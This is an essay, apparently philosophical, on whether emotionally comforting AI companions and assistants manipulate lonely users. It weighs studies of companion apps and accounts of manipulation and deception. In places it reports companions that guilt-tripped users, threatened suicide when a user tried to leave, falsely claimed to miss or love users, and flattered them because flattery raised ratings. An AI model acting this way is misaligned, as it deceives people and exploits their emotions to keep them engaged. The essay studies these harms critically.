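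In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a second paper about the same 16 people, Chen and Hiniker (2026) look at what the companions wrote. Much of it wasn't comforting. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion's reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman had modeled her companion on a possessive character from a book, and it threatened suicide when she tried to leave. These messages pressured people by making them feel responsible for the companion.

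Many companions also claimed to be real or to be in love. One man said that both he and his companion knew she was virtual, but "I still feel that she exists". His feelings did not match his beliefs, like those of the airline passenger who is afraid despite knowing that flying is safe. But four of the 16 participants wondered whether they might someday share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death, or firmly believed that they would. False beliefs could explain much of their companions' influence on these four.

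These interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show what caused any of this. Chen and Hiniker recruited mostly through online communities for users of AI companions and from people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so people who tried a companion for a week and got bored would be underrepresented. The interviews do show that the same relationship can help someone in one respect and make her life worse in another, which a single well-being score would hide.

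### Reliance and loss

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, rather than asking people how they use companions. They looked for 14 kinds of behavior that earlier research had linked to overreliance on AI. They define overreliance as reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or has reduced the person's autonomy, regardless of how many hours they spend with the AI.

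At least one of these behaviors appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63%), but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 12 conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found that some patterns of reliance often occurred alongside harm, but that reliance didn't necessarily lead to it. Someone who is already in trouble may well rely on a companion more, so the harm could also explain the reliance.

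The 63% doesn't mean that most users have a habit they can't control. In the larger set of donated chats, only 63 people's files showed when they had written their messages, and half of these histories covered about two and a half hours or less. That is long enough for someone to ask for comfort repeatedly, but too short to show whether they will still be doing it months later. The transcripts also don't show whether someone gave up time with a friend to chat or had nobody to spend it with.

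People's distress when they lose a companion is stronger evidence of attachment. Some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate shut down, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it colder, the user felt rejected and manipulated, although they had never thought it was human.

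Grief like this shows that people cared about what they lost, but not that anyone manipulated them into caring, since people also grieve for friends and dogs. The Reddit user quit once the companion was no longer warm, which suggests that its warmth mattered to them more than the routine of opening the app.

### Does it make people less lonely?

The strongest argument for comforting systems is that they help lonely people. In an earlier study by De Freitas and other researchers, participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues summarize this work as showing that such conversations can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard.

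This doesn't necessarily contradict the four-week trial, which found almost no effect on social health, because that trial mostly compared warm models with cold ones. If both kinds reduced loneliness equally, the trial would show no difference between them. People who spent a month discussing personal matters had no better emotional health than those who had only one conversation. That comparison is rough, but it counts against a large lasting benefit. The benefit could also be real but brief, like the improvement in mood that faded over the month.

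Briefly feeling less alone at three in the morning can be worth something to a person, even if her loneliness score is no different later. Lonely people may also benefit more than the average British adult, who is less lonely to begin with.

In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an audio report, De Freitas says that in theory developers could provide the benefits of companions without the harms. His own audit of the apps supports this for goodbyes, since the companion Flourish let people leave. A harm that comes from the comfort itself would be harder to remove. If Mara calls her friends less because the assistant makes her feel heard, changing how it says goodbye won't fix that.

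Evidence of a benefit doesn't rule out manipulation, as the case of Barnhill's nurse shows, but it does mean a critic can no longer assume that people who keep coming back are worse off.

### Measuring comfort, habit and endorsement

None of these studies isolated the kind of comfort that Mara gets. To do that, researchers would need to compare two assistants that say only true things and claim no feelings, one more comforting than the other. They would also have to check what users came to believe. If users became more attached to the more comforting assistant without forming any false beliefs, that would be much better evidence of influence through emotion alone than anything available now.

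They also did not test whether people still opened the assistant when they didn't need comforting, which would help distinguish a habit from a preference. Researchers could test this by asking regular users to record their mood several times a day. With permission, they could also count users' calls to friends, which would be more reliable than asking users whether they had become less sociable.

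Chatbot conversations are private, which makes them hard to study. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is trying to get around this by reading court documents from cases in which people say a chatbot caused harm, and by developing simulated conversations between chatbots and artificial users. The project could help identify warning signs. But court documents mostly describe relationships that went badly, and researchers can't learn from simulated conversations whether a real user would be glad of her habit.

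The biggest gap is what people would think if they knew how the habit had formed. Cheng and colleagues came close to measuring this. In their experiments with people's own conflicts, they told all participants whether the chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree, but only after participants had rated it and said whether they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, and asking the same questions again after the disclosure would have tested this.

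Reminding people that they are talking to an AI is no substitute for showing them how it draws them back. Some of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed already knew that their companions were AI and found such reminders painful. They would have learned more from seeing which of the companions' messages had brought them back and what the company had done to make that happen.

A better study would recruit people who had used an assistant every night for several months. The researchers would show half of them how the developer had tuned the replies and how their own use had changed, with examples from their conversations. The other half would get a general description of how language models work. Everyone would then take a month off from the assistant before deciding whether to start again, so that habit had less influence on the decision.

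If most of the people who saw the explanation went back and were glad to, it would be hard to argue that the developer had given them a desire they would have rejected. If many more of them stayed away than in the other group, that would be evidence that they had been going along with something they wouldn't have accepted if they had understood it. Some would probably go back and wish they hadn't, so the researchers would need to ask about that too.

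## Whether a system without intentions or feelings can manipulate

Even if a study showed that Mara's assistant had given her a habit she would have rejected, we might not know who had manipulated her, because the assistant may have no intentions and its developer may have meant only to raise its ratings. The assistant may also have no feelings, so if it tells Mara that it missed her, this looks like deception. People who think manipulation requires deception could then say that the assistant's comfort manipulates her by deceiving her.

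### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

The philosopher Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologizes for manipulating a friend and adds that she didn't mean to and hadn't realized she was doing it. That would be a normal apology for stepping on someone's foot, but it sounds odd for manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use her example to introduce two requirements that a definition of manipulation might include. The general one is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. The specific one is that the manipulator must have a particular intention, which in Noggle's account is to lead someone away from ideal beliefs, desires or emotions.

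The specific requirement is doubtful even for people. In a 2014 example by the philosopher Kate Manne, a woman called Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she would like. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan isn't conscious of any such aim. If someone accused her of manipulation, she might sincerely reply that she just likes giving presents.

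Joan may have the intention without being aware of it, since people often understand their own motives worse than their relatives do. If so, the example doesn't help us with a program, which may have no hidden motives either.

Baron's proposal is less demanding than Noggle's. She thinks a manipulator tries to get other people to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. A man who speeds past a school because he is late doesn't want to hit a child, but he is still at fault for the way he drives. Likewise, Joan wants attention and doesn't consider what her gifts are doing to her relatives. On Baron's account, but not on Noggle's, a grandmother who sincerely believes you should feel terrible is also manipulating you if she never considered whether you deserved it.

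This account still requires an aim, so it can't apply to an assistant that has none. But it can apply to the developer, which wants people to rate the assistant highly and keep using it. A developer is reckless if it knows that training on ratings can produce flattery and excessive comfort but doesn't check for them. Developers have had little excuse for not knowing this since OpenAI described what went wrong with GPT-4o in 2025. A developer that tested carefully for these effects wouldn't be reckless just because its tests missed some of them.

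### Machine, designer or neither?

One option is to keep the general requirement and say that machines never manipulate anyone. They would then be instruments, like the letter a swindler sends. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, technology could still make a person's manipulation more effective. This view has the advantage of directing blame at people, who can respond to it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) reports that most people think AI systems lack intentions, although recent progress has reopened the debate. But even if Mara's assistant intends to comfort her, it may not intend to lead her astray.

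This option is harder to defend when the people involved had no bad intentions either. Klenk gives the example of software that tests several versions of a web page on visitors and automatically keeps the most effective one. That version may rely on dark patterns, but the person who ran the test only wanted more sales and may never have looked at how the page got them. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, nobody manipulated the customers. Yet we would call the same page manipulative if a designer had deliberately made it that way.

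We could try to trace the influence back to the people who built the system, which is easiest when they use it as a tool. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates the worry about people using AI to manipulate others from the worry that AI agents will manipulate people because they are maximizing some narrow objective. Occasionally a builder admits to an intention. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that its creators knew they were exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology. But Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, argues that even here, what Parker or the company intended is only tenuously connected to how the site influences a particular person.

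The connection is weaker still in Mara's case. The assistant's developer intended it to get higher scores and had no intentions about what it should say about her friend. Baron's account fits this case better than Noggle's, because a person can be reckless about harms she hasn't pictured in detail, just as a speeding driver can be reckless without knowing which child might cross the road.

Another option is to say that machines manipulate only in a loose sense, as when we say that a chess program "wants" to trade queens. Klenk credits the philosopher Sven Nyholm with the idea that we might speak as if generative AI manipulates. Jessica Pepp and colleagues discuss a similar view, that it hardly matters whether machines literally manipulate people as long as describing them that way helps us understand our dealings with them.

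Describing an app as if it intended to manipulate us is fine for warning a friend about it. But we can describe almost anything this way, including a slot machine or an open packet of biscuits. To decide which of these descriptions to take seriously, we still have to answer our original question of what a machine must have in common with a human manipulator.

Pepp and colleagues tentatively favor changing our concept of manipulation so that it fits machines better, and a concept that requires no intention would do this. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post that defends such a concept, contrasts a person seen by a man called Daniel with an algorithm tuned to hold his attention. The person looks the way they do for reasons unrelated to how Daniel is likely to react, while the algorithm chooses what to show him based on his likely reaction. The post concludes that the algorithm itself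 can be the manipulator, whatever its engineers intended.

We can hold what AI systems write to a standard without blaming the systems, just as we can call a car's brakes dangerous without blaming the brakes, and then ask who should have fixed them. Blaming an algorithm makes no sense, and it might help a company avoid responsibility. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that the standards for AI writing should be stricter than the ones we ordinarily apply to people. We could agree without thinking that programs have worse motives than people, because a program can reach millions of people at once.

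It also helps to consider the target. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and he thinks this would make no difference to whether Othello's beliefs were manipulated. If Othello had suspected Desdemona because of a bad dream, that would have been tragic but not manipulation. Klenk thinks the difference is that with Iago, an injustice explains Othello's belief.

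He thinks someone can be manipulated by a thing that can't manipulate in the full sense. The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because we picture the cyborg scheming as Iago did. An assistant trained on ratings doesn't obviously scheme. It is somewhere between the cyborg and the dream, and we would have to say what injustice Mara has suffered to apply Klenk's theory to the assistant.

### Influence that isn't there to reveal reasons

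On Klenk's other account, a manipulator doesn't care whether his influence reveals reasons to people. This account is more useful for working out what to look for in a machine. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which Frankfurt defined as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk now speaks of "indifference" rather than "carelessness" because a manipulator may still plan carefully.

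On this account, someone who influences another person without manipulating her meets two conditions:

1. Her method reveals reasons to the other person.
2. If it hadn't, she would have chosen a different method.

Anyone who fails either condition is manipulating. Klenk borrows an example from Gorin, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, only because good arguments win their votes. She meets the first condition but not the second. Someone can also reveal reasons without arguing, by using a picture or a display of emotion that helps another person recognize a reason and respond to it.

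To apply this to machines, Klenk asks about the function of an influence instead of anyone's motives. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, not to show them why a video is worth their time, so on Klenk's account its influence is manipulative even if nobody intended to mislead them.

We can test the account on an assistant that its developer selected only for ratings. Of the two true replies about Mara's friend, the assistant usually gives the comforting one because the reward model scores it higher. That reply doesn't reveal Mara's reason to call her friend back, so the assistant seems to fail the first condition. If the scores were reversed, the assistant would usually remind her of the two calls she never returned. That reply does reveal a reason, but the assistant would give it only because of the score, and so would fail the second condition, like the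 politician. The account therefore seems to imply that this assistant manipulates Mara whatever it says.

This overlooks that raters sometimes prefer a reply because it gives them a reason. A teacher who keeps the explanations her pupils find clearest also selects by feedback, and she isn't manipulating them. Klenk could say that the answer depends on why people press the thumbs-up button. A rating carries some information about reasons if people gave it because the reply helped them understand something, but much less if they gave it because the reply was soothing. This probably varies with the subject, and ratings are less informative about reasons when the reply concerns a quarrel with a friend than when it concerns a chemistry problem.

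Klenk also holds that an influence either is manipulation or isn't, though some manipulation is worse. This view is hard to apply to real assistants, whose developers combine user ratings with other signals, such as correctness. It would be strange if an assistant stopped manipulating people when the weight given to ratings fell from 31% of the combined score to 30%. It seems better to say that an assistant can be more or less indifferent to people's reasons.

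Klenk suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A developer could ask experienced counselors to answer a sample of messages like Mara's, then compare their answers with the assistant's to see what it leaves out. This wouldn't detect someone like the politician, whose arguments are already good, but it would detect the missing phone calls.

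### The thermostat and the pop song

An account of manipulation that doesn't require intentions could cover too much. Klenk himself sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

On Klenk's account, an ordinary thermostat doesn't manipulate anyone. He defines manipulation as a kind of social influence, which has the function of affecting other agents, and a thermostat's function is to warm a room. But suppose a shop installs one that learns from door sensors which temperature keeps customers inside longest. Its function is now to affect people, and it does so without showing them reasons to stay. Klenk's account implies that it manipulates them. This is a little surprising but not absurd, since we might well say the same of a shopkeeper who worked out the temperature himself.

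The pop song is a harder case. A songwriter who wants people to replay her song tries out six choruses on her friends and keeps the one they can't stop humming. She chooses the chorus for its effect on listeners, but most of us wouldn't say that she manipulates them.

Klenk could reply that the chorus does reveal a reason to play the song, which is that it's enjoyable. But the same defense would apply to the comforting replies of Mara's assistant, which reveal that talking to it feels good. If enjoyment counts as a reason, Klenk's account excuses the assistant too easily, and if it doesn't, a great deal of music is manipulation. Klenk might accept the second result, since he thinks lovers, parents and joking friends often manipulate each other harmlessly. But his account would then have the same drawback as the Pleasurable-Ends Model, which counted sweetened porridge as manipulation.

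A better account would consider what people rely on an influence for. People don't rely on a song for advice about whether to call a friend. But when Mara describes her friend's silence to the assistant and asks what to make of it, she is relying on it to help her understand her situation, and a reply that its developer selected only to please her fails her in that respect. If she asks for a bedtime story, she just wants to enjoy it, and there is nothing wrong with selecting the story that people enjoy most.

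Klenk doubts that we need to consider the context to identify manipulation, though he thinks the context affects whether manipulation is wrong. But Jongepier and Klenk ask whether manipulation can occur only where there are duties of care, and whether a manipulator must be able to follow such duties. A program may not be able to follow them, but its developer can. So we can judge the assistant's influence by its function, and ask whether the developer was reckless in letting the assistant work that way.

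### "I missed you"

Suppose Mara comes back after a week away and the assistant writes "I missed you". Someone who thinks manipulation requires deception can say that this is ordinary manipulation by deception, because the assistant didn't miss her. If she feels loved and stays up talking, a falsehood has influenced her, and we don't need a special theory of manipulation through comfort to explain this.

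This reply is serious because the companions in many of the studies did claim to have feelings. But on the traditional definition, deception has to be intentional too, so an assistant without intentions can't deceive Mara. A defender of the reply would have to blame a developer who meant users to believe such claims, or adopt a definition like Krstić's, which is based on function instead of intention.

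In 2020 the philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. An assistant that claims to have made a booking when the booking failed is an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as missing someone.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that the robot does have. For example, a robot might turn its head away as if to give you privacy while a camera in its back goes on recording.

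Danaher thinks hidden state deception is the most worrying kind and can amount to betrayal. He doubts that the superficial kind is really deception. He argues that we can't look inside other people, so we judge whether they care about us by how they behave. If a robot consistently behaved as though it cared, we would have the same grounds for saying that it did.

This argument gives little support to "I missed you". We expect someone who missed us to have acted differently while we were away, perhaps by checking the phone or being distracted at dinner. Mara's assistant did nothing about her between conversations, so its behavior isn't consistent with missing her, even if we ignore how it works. "That sounds painful" is easier to defend, because it is a remark about her situation.

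Danaher's hidden kind of deception may matter more to Mara. While the assistant seems only to be listening, its developer might be recording which replies bring her back and using this to shape later ones. If so, she could know that the assistant feels nothing and still be mistaken about what it is doing.

### Is it a kind of fiction?

Mara knows the assistant is a program, so perhaps she doesn't believe it missed her. People cry over characters in novels without believing they exist. The philosopher Kendall Walton described a man, Charles, who shrinks into his seat when a green slime in a horror film comes towards the camera, but who doesn't call the police. Walton thought Charles was playing a game of make-believe. If Mara is doing the same, "I missed you" deceives her no more than an actor deceives an audience.

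Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, gives a related explanation. Generative AI invites people to experience what it writes as if someone had meant it, even if they don't believe it is conscious. He describes a woman in a café talking to an old friend, a chatbot that reassured her when she lost her job. She may know it is a chatbot and still find it reassuring. This may also be why people stayed to talk when a chatbot "grabbed" their arm.

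But Mara's conversations differ from a novel because the assistant talks about her real life, and she acts on what it says. Anna Karenina doesn't know about your divorce, and you don't ask her whether to answer an email from your ex-husband. Knowing that something is a performance may not stop it from affecting what you do. If an actor stepped down from the stage during the intermission, took your hand and begged you not to go home, you might miss your last train even though you knew he was acting.

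The fiction reply also doesn't apply to users who stop pretending, such as the young adults who thought they might someday share a reality with their companions. The deception view may well be right about these users.

The fiction reply implies that the assistant doesn't deceive users who know the facts, but "I missed you" can still affect what those users do. If a developer uses the line to keep them talking when they had meant to go to bed, and we think this is manipulation, then manipulation doesn't require deception.

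### An assistant that claims no feelings

Another version of Mara's assistant never claims to have feelings. It doesn't say that it missed her, that it cares or that it's glad she came. When she writes about her friend, it answers, "Two weeks is a long time to hear nothing from someone you love."

Mara may still feel that someone is on her side. The assistant still has its conversational design and apparent memory, which Klenk thinks strengthen the impression that someone is there. A defender of the deception view might therefore say that the assistant is still pretending to care, even if it never says that it cares. But a leaflet for people going through a divorce can also say that the nights are hard and that this will pass. It comforts readers its author will never meet, and nobody thinks it deceives them about a friendship.

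So there may be no deception about feelings left, but Mara can still complain about the phone calls. She asked for help understanding a silence and got the reply that people like best. She would have this complaint even if the assistant opened every conversation by reminding her that it is a program. The complaint is really against the developer, which kept what pleased people like her without checking whether it helped them understand what was going on.

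Suppose, finally, that the assistant does mention the calls, because raters happen to slightly prefer candor. Mara calls her friend, and they make up. The assistant has served her well, and it would be odd for her to feel manipulated. But if the developer cares only about ratings, the developer will keep the candor only as long as raters like it. After the next update, the assistant might stop mentioning such things, and Mara would have no way of knowing what it had left out.

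## Objections to calling comfort manipulation

Many people would find it absurd to accuse Mara's developer of manipulating her. She was miserable, asked for comfort and got some. Besides the objection that nobody intended to lead her astray, there are at least five reasons to doubt the charge, and each is sound in some cases.

### She wants it and would choose it again

The simplest defense of the assistant goes like this:

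1. Mara wants to feel better at night, and she wanted this before she had ever used the assistant.
2. The assistant makes her feel better, and she would choose it again.
3. Giving someone what she wants, on terms she accepts, isn't manipulating her.

The developer profits from this, just as a baker profits from selling bread. *Commercial Online Choice Architecture* (Nys and Engelen, 2022) discusses apps and websites that companies design to make money, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's, the brewer's and the baker's regard for their own interest, not to their kindness. When buyer and seller both get what they want and either can walk away, the market seems to respect people's choices. Nys and Engelen also think that people are too quick to disown their choices. They find it a poor excuse when someone watches a whole series in one night and says she didn't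 really want to, because giving in shows something about what she cares about.

The usual reply is that the influence may have shaped what the person wants, as it did for the man whom a betting company trained to gamble. In Mara's case, the first premise covers only her wish for comfort, which she had before she used the assistant. Over three months of use, she came to prefer turning to the assistant before anyone else. Her saying that she would choose it again is good evidence that she wants comfort, but weaker evidence that she would have wanted to get it this way. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper about manipulating people for their own good, makes a related point about love. If someone engineers a romance for you when you don't want one, you may well be glad later, because love tends to change people's priorities, but that doesn't show you were open to having yours changed.

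But by this reasoning, friendship could also count as manipulation. Long friendships change what we want, and nobody expects a friend to show that we would have wanted his company before we met him. The critic therefore has to find something else wrong with how the want came about.

Nys and Engelen suggest that a company can be at fault even when it sells people things they want and approve of. Suppose a company knows that a woman loves running and thinks it is good for her, and it uses this to push its running shoes at her. Nys and Engelen think she remains autonomous but that the company exploits her autonomy, because it appeals to her values only when doing so works and is indifferent to whether she governs her own life.

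This seems unfair to the shoe company. The buyer can run in the shoes and find out whether they are any good, so the company's indifference doesn't matter much. Indifference matters more when someone can't judge what she is getting, as when Mara receives a soothing reply that leaves something out.

The objection still holds for many users. Someone who was already looking for comfort, and who would choose the same assistant again after a few months without it, has no grounds to complain about getting what she wanted.

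### Friends and nurses do it too

People often comfort each other by influencing how they feel. A nurse asks about a patient's grandchildren while inserting a needle, and a friend says "you'll be fine" in a tone that matters more than the words. If soothing Mara is manipulation, these people seem to be manipulators too. So either soothing her isn't manipulation, or calling it manipulation isn't much of a criticism.

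Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, makes the most developed case for the second option. He thinks manipulating people involves treating them like mechanisms to operate. He doesn't think this is typically bad, since so much of social life relies on it. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, a chapter of the book, he argues that politeness and privacy often depend on it. An example would be a guest who keeps steering the conversation away from her host's divorce.

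In a later paper, Cohen rejects the view that all this is true but regrettable, as having to lock our doors might be. He argues that manipulation is too central to a good human life to be bad in itself, because it helps people cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand each other in situations where reasoning would fail or make things worse. Buss had already said something similar about romantic love.

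Cohen may well be right about manipulation in general, but we can't infer much about particular cases from that. Most lies are probably harmless too, but that doesn't make a particular lie to a business partner harmless. As with training someone's habits, we have to look at the purpose of the comfort and at what happens when it ought to stop.

Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* gives two examples that show why the purpose of comfort matters. During the Second World War, a Lutheran pastor told American troops that God was aiming their bullets at the Japanese and protecting them from Japanese bullets. The philosopher John Rawls, who was there, was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false and had said it to comfort them. Sunstein thinks the pastor treated the soldiers with contempt. Sunstein's other example is his mother. When his father had a brain tumor and about a year to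 live, she told him the hospital had found nothing serious. Sunstein doesn't know whether she was wrong to do so.

The pastor and Sunstein's mother both comforted people with a falsehood, so the falsehood alone doesn't explain why the pastor seems so much worse. Perhaps it is because his comfort also suited an army that needed men to fight, while she seems only to have wanted to spare her husband. To test this, suppose the pastor had instead told the men, truthfully, that they were well trained and that their friends would be beside them. This would usually be kind, but if he said it to keep them from asking whether a pointless attack should go ahead, they would still have a complaint against him.

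Comfort from other people also tends to stop by itself. Friends get tired or want to talk about their own problems, the nurse's patient goes home, and a good therapist tells her client when he no longer needs her. Mara's assistant never gets tired, so its comfort will stop at the right time only if the developer arranges for that.

Comfort can be innocent even if it never ends. An eighty-five-year-old widower may want someone to talk to every evening for the rest of his life, and few people would criticize a neighbor who obliged. Whether the comfort is innocent depends on whether the neighbor would notice, and do something, if the visits started to keep the widower from seeing his daughter.

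The objection is right that there is nothing wrong with soothing people through their feelings, even when a program does it. But a developer can excuse its assistant by comparing it to a nurse only if the assistant's comfort is for the user's sake, as a nurse's is.

### Amélie and the pleasant manipulator

In the French film *Amélie*, a sweet but awkward young woman secretly sets out to make people happy. She brings about an unlikely love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to make up before he died. Amélie wants nothing for herself, and most of what she does seems to turn out well. If she does anything wrong, selfish aims or unhappy results can't explain why it is wrong.

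*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* describes the manipulator as creepy, and argues that the people she manipulated would have had a fair complaint if they had found out. Its explanation depends on what it calls the veto power view of well-being, which holds that love, pleasure and other good things benefit you only if you are willing to have them. If you don't want a love affair because you are getting over someone or busy with a big project, a person who arranges one for you does you no good, however blissful it is. You can also object to the method. You might be looking for love and still not want your friends to seat you next to a suitable stranger at dinner. In either case, the manipulator can at best do no harm, so she has no benefit to weigh against the risks.

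The paper allows for surprise parties, because friends can often presume that someone would welcome one. It also allows for emergencies, such as a depression so deep that a person hardly wants anything. But Amélie barely knows most of the people she helps, so she has no basis for presuming that they would want her help.

The veto power view seems too strong. Suppose a man never wanted a dog, but his family spends months softening him up until he takes one in, and he dotes on it for ten years. He seems to have benefited. A defender of the view could say that his family changed his interests instead of serving the ones he had at the time, but this is a strained way to describe someone so happy with his dog. We also don't need the view to explain why he might complain, because he can love the dog and still be annoyed that his family plotted to change his mind.

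Amélie deceives the widow, so that case is a poor test of whether truthful comfort can be wrong. The love affair is a better one if we imagine that Amélie told the couple nothing false and only arranged for them to keep running into each other. They might still mind learning that a near-stranger had staged their romance. Some couples would find it funny, though, and it would be hard to tell those couples that they ought to be upset.

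Facebook did something similar on a much larger scale in 2012, when it changed what 689,003 users saw for a week, showing some fewer negative posts and others fewer positive ones. Sunstein reports that those who saw fewer negative posts also wrote fewer. The experiment measured what people expressed online, which may differ from what they felt, but it caused widespread alarm. Sunstein attributes the alarm to the implication that a platform could choose to make people sadder or angrier, or happier and more forgiving. Probably few of the people who objected would have been satisfied to learn that Facebook had shown them fewer negative posts.

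Mara is in one way better placed than Amélie's neighbors because she asked for comfort, but she didn't ask a company to find out what keeps her coming back. Her developer also has less excuse for not asking her than friends have when they plan a surprise party. The friends can't ask the guest of honor without spoiling the surprise, but comfort often works on people who know exactly where it comes from, so the developer could ask Mara what she would welcome.

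### Feeling is part of thinking well

Critics of manipulation often say that it bypasses reason. Someone could object that comfort doesn't, because feelings are part of how people reason. For example, a woman who felt nothing when her oldest friend stopped calling would be missing something about her situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions appeals to the Golden Rule, in which one person asks another to imagine how it would feel to be treated the way they are about to treat someone else. These appeals often influence people's feelings more than their beliefs about the facts, but it is hard to believe that they are all manipulative.

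Cohen rejects the sharp contrast between respectful influence through reasoning and disrespectful influence through soft power. He thinks we can use soft power on people while still treating them as rational, and that we can respect people without treating them as rational at that moment. He gives play as an example of the second. A friend who pulls faces until you stop sulking isn't insulting you, even though she offers no argument.

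Nys and Engelen add that people make most of their decisions under some non-rational influence. Someone may choose whom to marry partly on a hunch, and we respect the choice anyway. If we objected to every decision influenced this way, we would set a standard that hardly anyone meets, which Nys and Engelen call the Raising the Bar Problem. If Mara hadn't talked to the assistant, she might have decided what to do about her friend while tired and cross, which wouldn't have been any more rational.

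A critic should accept nearly all of this. But if feelings are part of reasoning, anyone who changes Mara's feelings also changes how she reasons. Suppose the two weeks of silence make her uneasy. The unease might have led her to check her phone and find the two calls she never returned, but if the assistant soothes her within a minute, she has no reason to look. Suppose also that a man is too frightened to open a letter from the hospital, and a friend calms him until he can read it. Both feel better after hearing something true, but being calm helps the man find out something important and keeps Mara from doing so.

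The fact that Mara's mood would have affected her decision anyway is also no excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man called Jones (not Rudinow's) who is on his way to a job interview on a packed subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other. Jones uses this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Someone would have jostled his rival anyway, but that doesn't make it acceptable for Jones to push him. Nys and Engelen likewise see nothing wrong with choosing a partner on a hunch, but they object when someone deliberately plays on your hunches to get you to choose the partner who suits him.

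Before we condemn comfort for working through feeling, we need to know which feeling it took away and what that feeling would have led to. Often the feeling would only have kept Mara awake for another hour, and she is better off without it.

### Looking down on lonely people

The writer Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a 2015 book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe sales practices that they consider manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suspects that the economists call these practices manipulative because they find the customers' choices irrational. She accuses them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and lower in class than they are.

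Critics of comforting assistants could mistake their own sadness about lonely people for evidence of manipulation. A man with plenty of friends might hear that Mara talks to a program every night, find this sad, and conclude that someone must have manipulated her. He might not think so if she spent every evening reading novels. He also doesn't have to live with the alternative, which for some people is an empty apartment. Most of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought their AI romances had been good for them, and finding those romances sad is not a good enough reason to overrule their judgment.

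Lonely people, like anyone else, usually know their own lives best. Sunstein adds that even when people don't, they can learn from their mistakes and may have a right to make them.

Critics should take this objection seriously, but they can answer it. An accusation of manipulation is against the developer, so the evidence should come from what the developer did. We can find out whether it kept whatever brought people back, and whether it ever checked how that affected them, without judging how Mara should spend her evenings.

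People who dislike paternalism have reason to dislike manipulation too. Sunstein argues on Kantian grounds that manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, since both deprive people of agency and insult their dignity. If Mara is entitled to run her own life, her friends shouldn't take the assistant away from her, and the developer shouldn't quietly make her want it.

It is also not contemptuous to say that loneliness makes people easier to influence. Hunger has a similar effect on people when they shop. Nys and Engelen describe reports from 2017 that Facebook could tell from teenagers' online behavior when they were feeling down. Advertisers could then have reached them when they were worried about their looks or weight. We can object to such targeting without having a low opinion of teenagers.

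We can check for contempt by imagining that the user is a popular surgeon with a happy marriage who uses the same assistant in the same way. If we would no longer accuse the developer of anything, we were probably judging Mara rather than the developer. This test doesn't apply when the developer has singled out lonely people because they are easier to keep as users, since the developer is then making use of their loneliness.

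The objection is right that preferring a program to one's friends isn't evidence of manipulation, and neither is having a preference that other people find hard to understand, though both are often treated as evidence. Even if someone is manipulating Mara, that doesn't settle whether anyone else should interfere.

### Is "manipulation" the right word?

Some accounts of manipulation are so broad that they count sweetened porridge and a catchy chorus as manipulation. A word that applies to so much hardly seems worth using as a criticism. Nys and Engelen call this the Catch All Problem and illustrate it with yawning. Seeing someone yawn makes you more likely to yawn, without any reasoning and often without your noticing, but people who yawn aren't manipulating anyone.

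We can also use plainer words for what might be wrong with Mara's assistant. If she can't stop using it, we can call that dependence. If it praises her too much, that is flattery, and if it doesn't mention the missed calls when she asks for advice, that is poor service. These problems need different solutions, so it helps to have different names for them. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, makes similar distinctions. It lists manipulation and the erosion of autonomy as separate risks, and it asks when support becomes dependency separately from when guidance becomes manipulation.

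Barnhill's advice in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation* (2022) supports this objection. She thinks that when people call an online influence manipulative, we should identify the specific feature that led them to say so and then ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. She advises against spending too long on whether the influence counts as manipulative according to some theory.

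This is good advice for most practical purposes. A developer will probably argue about the word if told that its assistant is manipulative. A specific finding, such as that the assistant left out the user's own part in the quarrel in forty of fifty test conversations, gives the developer a problem to fix.

But the plainer words "dependence", "flattery" and "poor service" don't show how the problems are connected. "Dependence" describes the user's condition, whatever caused it, and a diabetic depends on insulin without having been manipulated. "Flattery" describes what a reply says, and "poor service" could equally describe an app that is slow to load. If the assistant flatters Mara because flattery earned high ratings, leaves out the calls for the same reason, and keeps her coming back as a result, then "manipulation" is a reasonable name for the whole pattern.

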